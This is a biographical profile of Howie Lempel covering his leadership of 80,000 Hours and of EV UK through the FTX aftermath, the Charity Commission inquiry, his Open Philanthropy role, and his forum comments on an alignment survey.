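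In a note below Todd's, Lempel wrote that he did not currently expect major changes in strategic direction. He was excited about the existing plans to expand the organisation's "four programmes", presumably the website, podcast, job board and one-on-one advice described in the 2020 review. He promised an update on his plans after the second quarter.

80,000 Hours did not give its staff numbers in the announcement, but a reasonable guess is that Lempel took over a team of around 20. The organisation had 12.6 full-time equivalents at the end of 2018, hoped to hire about five more people in 2019, grew by about one in 2020 and planned to add 4.5 in 2021. It would have had about 23 by the end of 2021 if it made all the planned hires, or about 18 if it made only half of them.

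In its advertisement for Lempel's successor, 80,000 Hours wrote that the chief executive sets the strategy, including which audiences to reach and how to measure impact. The chief executive also hires and dismisses senior staff, manages relationships with major donors and deals with the organisation's most difficult problems. Lempel held the post for about six months before his leave began in mid-November 2022.

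### The succession

Mayer became interim chief executive in late 2022 and led the organisation for more than a year. Lempel kept the title of chief executive for most of that time while working elsewhere. In the autumn of 2023, 80,000 Hours announced that he would not return because he was moving to Open Philanthropy.

80,000 Hours was inconsistent about whether he had already left the post. Its vacancy notice of 29 November began "Our CEO Howie Lempel is leaving us", but in a podcast introduction from the same recruitment round it called him "our previous CEO". Both gave 10 December as the deadline for expressions of interest, so the difference is probably due to loose wording rather than a change in his position.

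80,000 Hours thought it would more likely than not choose someone from its own staff. A five-person selection committee, which included Wiblin and the philosopher William MacAskill, considered three internal candidates and dozens of others. It scored the leading candidates on qualities such as judgement, drive and understanding of the organisation, using staff surveys, work tests and the candidates' accounts of their biggest successes and mistakes. It also asked Lempel and Todd, both former chief executives, for their views.

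The committee chose Bowerman, and the boards of both Effective Ventures charities approved the choice. When 80,000 Hours announced the appointment in January 2024, Wiblin wrote that Bowerman's use of evidence in difficult strategic decisions had particularly impressed the committee. Mayer welcomed the decision and expected to become chief operations officer. The organisation expected to choose a new board under Bowerman as it left Effective Ventures.

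## What has he done since November 2022?

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and Lempel took over EV UK within days. He spent about a year dealing with the aftermath, then returned to Open Philanthropy and later moved into advisory work on AI.

### Why EV UK needed a chief executive

When FTX collapsed, EV UK held £3.3 million and $300,000 from FTX or its affiliates, according to *Charity Inquiry* (2024), a report by the Charity Commission, the charity regulator for England and Wales. EV UK trustee Nick Beckstead also ran the FTX Foundation, and fellow trustee William MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund.

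Because EV UK was legally responsible for all its projects, a claim over this money could affect every one of them. EV was badly prepared for that. *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (Robinson, 2024), a personal account by Lempel's counterpart at EV US, describes EV as having about a dozen projects with a combined budget of over $100 million. EV's only in-house lawyer in mid-2022 had started that July. Some projects had also spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, so they were using general funds that nobody had set aside for them.

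After the collapse, the boards took on much of the day-to-day management. They then appointed interim chief executives because they did not think trustees should do executives' work. By Robinson's count, this cut the number of main decision-makers across the two charities from seven to two.

A reader of the announcement asked who would be responsible for a major mistake. Effective Ventures replied that project leads still ran their own projects and answered for errors in them. The interim chief executives handled problems that affected a whole charity, such as the legal response to FTX. The boards were ultimately responsible for everything, including choosing the wrong leader or supervising one badly. Project leads still reported to the boards on most matters, although the chief executives could set policies that applied to them. So Brenton Mayer, who was standing in for Lempel at 80,000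 Hours, mostly reported to the board rather than to Lempel.

Another reader asked why EV needed two chief executives when multinational companies manage with one. EV answered that neither charity was part of the other, so each needed its own leadership. Robinson later wrote that having two boards and two chief executives made friction more likely in a crisis, but that he and Lempel "disagreed remarkably little".

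Readers also wondered whether the new structure would make projects too cautious. Someone replying for EV agreed, as a personal view, that this could happen if the interim chief executives took the blame for disasters but got no credit for the projects' successes. The boards planned to judge Lempel and Robinson partly on whether they left project leads room to be ambitious.

### The late announcement

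The boards announced Lempel's appointment on 30 January 2023, about eleven weeks after he started. They wrote in the announcement that they should have shared the news much sooner, and apologised. One reader did not understand the delay, since public companies usually report a new chief executive immediately, but allowed that EV might be under constraints unknown to outsiders.

They said they were publishing now so that the chief executives could speak for the charities, which had urgent news to share. On the same day, the Charity Commission announced an inquiry into EV UK that it had opened on 19 December, and Lempel published the charity's response. The boards probably introduced him when they did because of the inquiry.

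The boards also promised a post explaining why EV had said so little since FTX collapsed. Robinson gave a full explanation in October 2024, 21 months later. EV's lawyers had repeatedly warned that public statements carried serious legal risk, so in November and December 2022 EV required central approval for anything its staff or trustees said publicly about FTX. It relaxed the rule slightly in late December and much further in February 2023.

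Robinson thought the policy had made it harder for people in effective altruism to understand what had happened, and had damaged trust in the movement's leaders. But he was unsure whether adopting it had been a mistake, because it might have prevented undeserved lawsuits. He had mostly deferred to colleagues on the policy and did not describe Lempel's part in it.

### The Charity Commission's inquiry

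Lempel (2023), in *Statement On Charity Commission Inquiry Into Effective Ventures Foundation UK*, wrote that the charity (EV UK) would cooperate fully and did not rely on FTX money for its future operations. In a forum post, *Regulatory inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK*, he said he was "not particularly surprised" by the inquiry, given the scale of FTX's collapse, the money EV UK had received and the two trustees' links to FTX. He explained that an inquiry was not an accusation, but that the Commission could demand documents and answers and could replace trustees. He was reluctant to guess at the Commission's reasons and did not know how much he could share before the inquiry ended.

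Some readers expected a bad result. One skimmed ten old inquiry reports and found that four of the organisations had closed and another four had new or disqualified trustees, or a similar outcome. Others pointed out that many published cases involved much smaller charities or began with obvious wrongdoing, which made them a poor guide to EV UK's chances.

The Commission published its report on 22 May 2024, about six months after Lempel left, and concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly". They had set the FTX money aside and obtained a Defence against Money Laundering from the National Crime Agency, which protects an organisation that needs to handle money it suspects may be criminal. After taking legal advice, the charity settled with FTX's bankruptcy estate and returned $4,246,503, nearly all the FTX money it had held in November 2022.

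The Commission did find weaknesses, but the main ones predated Lempel's arrival. EV UK did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts of interest until October 2022. It had not followed or regularly reviewed its financial policies as its income grew, and had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The Commission found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts over the FTX money, although it thought the lack of a formal process had put the charity at risk. Both trustees with links to FTX resigned during the inquiry.

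Effective Ventures (2024) quoted the finding on conflicts and wrote that it had begun strengthening its policies before the inquiry opened.

The Commission credited the trustees, who are legally responsible for the charity, and did not name Lempel. He was probably closely involved, since he had just taken over when the trustees first reported the FTX problem to the Commission on 19 November 2022. The Commission's praise is evidence of how the charity handled the crisis, but it does not show which parts of the work were his.

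### Changes during his year

Robinson also did not credit Lempel with any particular reform. He named Lempel among the people he worked with to reform EV and wrote that they had deliberately divided some of the work.

The two charities hired a full-time legal team and more experienced finance staff. They adopted rules to stop projects from running out of money and began checking the background of anyone who gave, or seemed likely to give, more than $50,000. Robinson doubted that these checks would have exposed the fraud at FTX. He thought that would have required at least a financial audit by experts.

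EV also hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz conducted dozens of interviews, reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents, and finished in September 2023. It found no evidence that anyone at EV had known about the fraud. The investigation and related work cost over $750,000 in legal fees. EV published the conclusion but kept the details confidential, partly to preserve legal privilege, so outsiders cannot check how Mintz reached it.

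In February 2023 the trustees reported a second serious incident to the Commission, this one unrelated to FTX. It was a safeguarding matter that involved a trustee and dated from before that person joined the board. The trustee resigned, and EV revised its misconduct policies. The Commission found no wider pattern, but in January 2024 it advised EV UK on strengthening its safeguarding policies. Robinson wrote that EV had made all the reforms in the Commission's report on its own initiative. The dates are consistent with that, but the Commission evidently thought the safeguarding policies needed more work.

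EV was short of staff throughout. Even with chief executives in place, the boards met for an hour twice a week for many months. Early in 2023, one team member left during a lull, believing the crisis work was nearly over, and several new problems arose almost immediately. Robinson thought EV should have hired more people, even if that meant leaving some urgent problems unsolved for longer.

### Handover to Rob Gledhill

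In October 2023 Lempel announced on behalf of Effective Ventures (EV) that Rob Gledhill would succeed him. Gledhill was head of groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of EV's projects, and had spent eight years as a consultant at Deloitte and McKinsey. Lempel wrote that EV UK clearly still needed a full-time chief executive.

Several colleagues thanked him in the comments. George Rosenfeld, EV UK's chief of staff according to his forum profile, wrote that few people could have done the job as well and admitted that he was "perhaps biased". A staff member at one of EV's projects wrote that Lempel's judgement had let the projects get on with their work without worrying much about the charity behind them. The praise is weak evidence of how well he did, because people rarely criticise a departing boss in such a thread, but the second comment at least describes a specific benefit.

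Around the time Lempel left, the boards decided to turn all of EV's projects into independent organisations. Robinson announced the decision in *EV updates* and later estimated that this would take up to two years.

### Second period at Open Philanthropy

Berger hired Lempel in autumn 2023 as a senior adviser on global catastrophic risks. Lempel started at the start of 2024 and became interim managing director about a month later. Berger called the job "a very big one" and wrote that they both wanted to try the arrangement before making it permanent, which he hoped to do.

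In March 2024, Berger described Lempel as one of Open Philanthropy's earliest employees, who had returned after seven years away. That would mean he first left around the start of 2017, which fits the other evidence.

Lempel now ran one of Open Philanthropy's two portfolios, which covered biosecurity, risks from advanced AI, and global catastrophic risk capacity building. Emily Oehlsen ran the other, global health and wellbeing. In 2023 the AI team had invited proposals for tests of what AI agents can do, and the biosecurity team had asked for information on using far-UVC light to reduce the spread of pathogens. The capacity building team had sought out grantees who lost funding when FTX's Future Fund collapsed.

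The collapse had also changed Open Philanthropy's plans for the whole portfolio. It had expected the Future Fund to give tens of billions of dollars to the same fields, and it now expected those fields to receive less than half as much future funding as before. Where it lacks clear data, Open Philanthropy assumes that returns to funding are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of a field's funding does about the same amount of good. Under this assumption, if a field's total funding halves, the next dollar does about twice as much good.

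On this reasoning, the collapse more than doubled the value of additional grants. The calculation is rough because it combines a default assumption with a forecast that Berger called very wrong in hindsight. Open Philanthropy also considered the fall in its own assets and the growing attention to AI. It decided to put more of its additional money into GCRs if it could find good enough opportunities, but set a higher standard for those grants to avoid the rash spending it associated with the FTX period.

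GCR grants had not grown much by the end of 2023, but Open Philanthropy had begun a large hiring round so it could make more of them later. Lempel took over the portfolio as Open Philanthropy was preparing to expand it. He did not have the final say on its grants, because Open Philanthropy recommends grants and its main funders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, control their own money. Berger wrote that both had become more involved and that some decisions staff had recently made alone would now reflect their views.

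The appointment did not become permanent. Lempel had left the interim post by early March 2025, so he held it for about thirteen months at most.

### Ties between the funder and its grantees

Lempel went from running two of Open Philanthropy's major grantees to leading half of its grantmaking. When Berger announced the appointment, he did not say whether Lempel would help decide on grants to either organization.

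Claire Zabel, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, had helped supervise Lempel as a member of EV UK's board, and a year later he led the portfolio she worked on. She stopped running the capacity building team at about the time of his appointment but continued to oversee biosecurity. Rosenfeld also moved from EV UK to Open Philanthropy, where he became deputy director of the GCR team.

Robinson moved in the opposite direction, from Open Philanthropy to EV US and then to CEA. Zabel was on the three-person committee that recommended him for the CEA job, according to Effective Ventures' *Zach Robinson will be CEA’s next CEO*. Anna Weldon, Open Philanthropy's director of internal operations, joined EV US's board in February 2024, according to *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams*.

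The forum post *Bad Omens in current EA Governance* criticised the concentration of control at EV. Its author found it very strange that organisations such as 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can were not independent of each other and one board could influence them all. The author later corrected significant errors in the post but thought the main point still held. The complaint was about EV's structure, not Lempel or Zabel, but staff moving between a funder and its grantees raise a similar concern about who can disagree with whom.

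On conflicts of interest, Robinson argued in his 2024 post that trustees need to understand effective altruism, and that people who understand it well are more likely to have personal and professional ties within it. Few people were both suitable and willing to do these jobs. EV had introduced disclosure forms for trustees and chief executives, and it asked trustees to declare conflicts whenever they voted. He worried slightly that trustees now recused themselves too often. For the CEA job, the committee had considered hundreds of candidates and used work tests that hid their names, which should have reduced any advantage Robinson had from knowing the people involved.

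Open Philanthropy also faced criticism over its influence on AI policy, a field in which it had funded organisations and experts since 2015. Berger welcomed the scrutiny and said he wanted more funders to enter the field. He also said that Open Philanthropy's grantees and staff disagreed deeply about how likely catastrophic risks were. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that it promotes a single view, but it does less to address the worry that one funder has a large say in which groups can afford to take part in the debate.

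### Advice on AI

Lempel now sits on Forethought's board and advises on the transition to AGI, but this work is less well documented. Forethought's profile of him does not name his clients or give a start date for either role. It lists Open Philanthropy among the places where he has held leadership roles, so it probably dates from after he left the interim post.

### Forum comments

In an undated comment, apparently his most recent on the Effective Altruism Forum, Lempel criticised a survey about AI alignment. Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, had put 14 statements to a panel of 14 researchers, then put the same statements and one more to forum users, who cast 1,444 votes. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* acknowledged near the end that the panel was probably more interested than most alignment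 researchers in non-human welfare and in "s-risks", or risks of suffering on an enormous scale.

Lempel thought this was "pretty understated" and belonged nearer the top. By his count, about five of the 14 worked mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, another focused on astronomical suffering, and at least one more was unusually concerned with suffering. That made about half the panel, and he doubted anyone would say that close to half of core alignment researchers worked on such subjects. Someone from CaML called this fair and offered to make it clearer at the top, but thought it helped to include people who had studied the subject in depth.

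His objection matters most for the statement that extra work on s-risks in AI is more important than extra work on existential risks. The panel leaned towards agreement, at 1.2 on a scale from −5 to 5, while forum users leaned equally far towards disagreement. This was the largest gap between the two groups, and the choice of panellists could explain much of it.

Some time after he left EV UK, Lempel agreed with another user that scrutiny of leaders made leadership positions harder to fill. He wrote that it put off shy people and favoured personality traits that were not all good. He compared this with politics, where he thought intense scrutiny was fair but was not happy with its effect on who runs for office. He did not know a good way to resolve the tension. Robinson had similarly found that public criticism made it harder to recruit chief executives and trustees for EV.

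In another comment, Lempel disputed that people who dislike criticism will usually admit it. He thought people in effective altruism gained respect by appearing to welcome criticism, so it could take more courage to call a criticism wrong than to thank the critic and make changes. He was unsure whether he had been more inclined to accept bad criticism or to reject good criticism.
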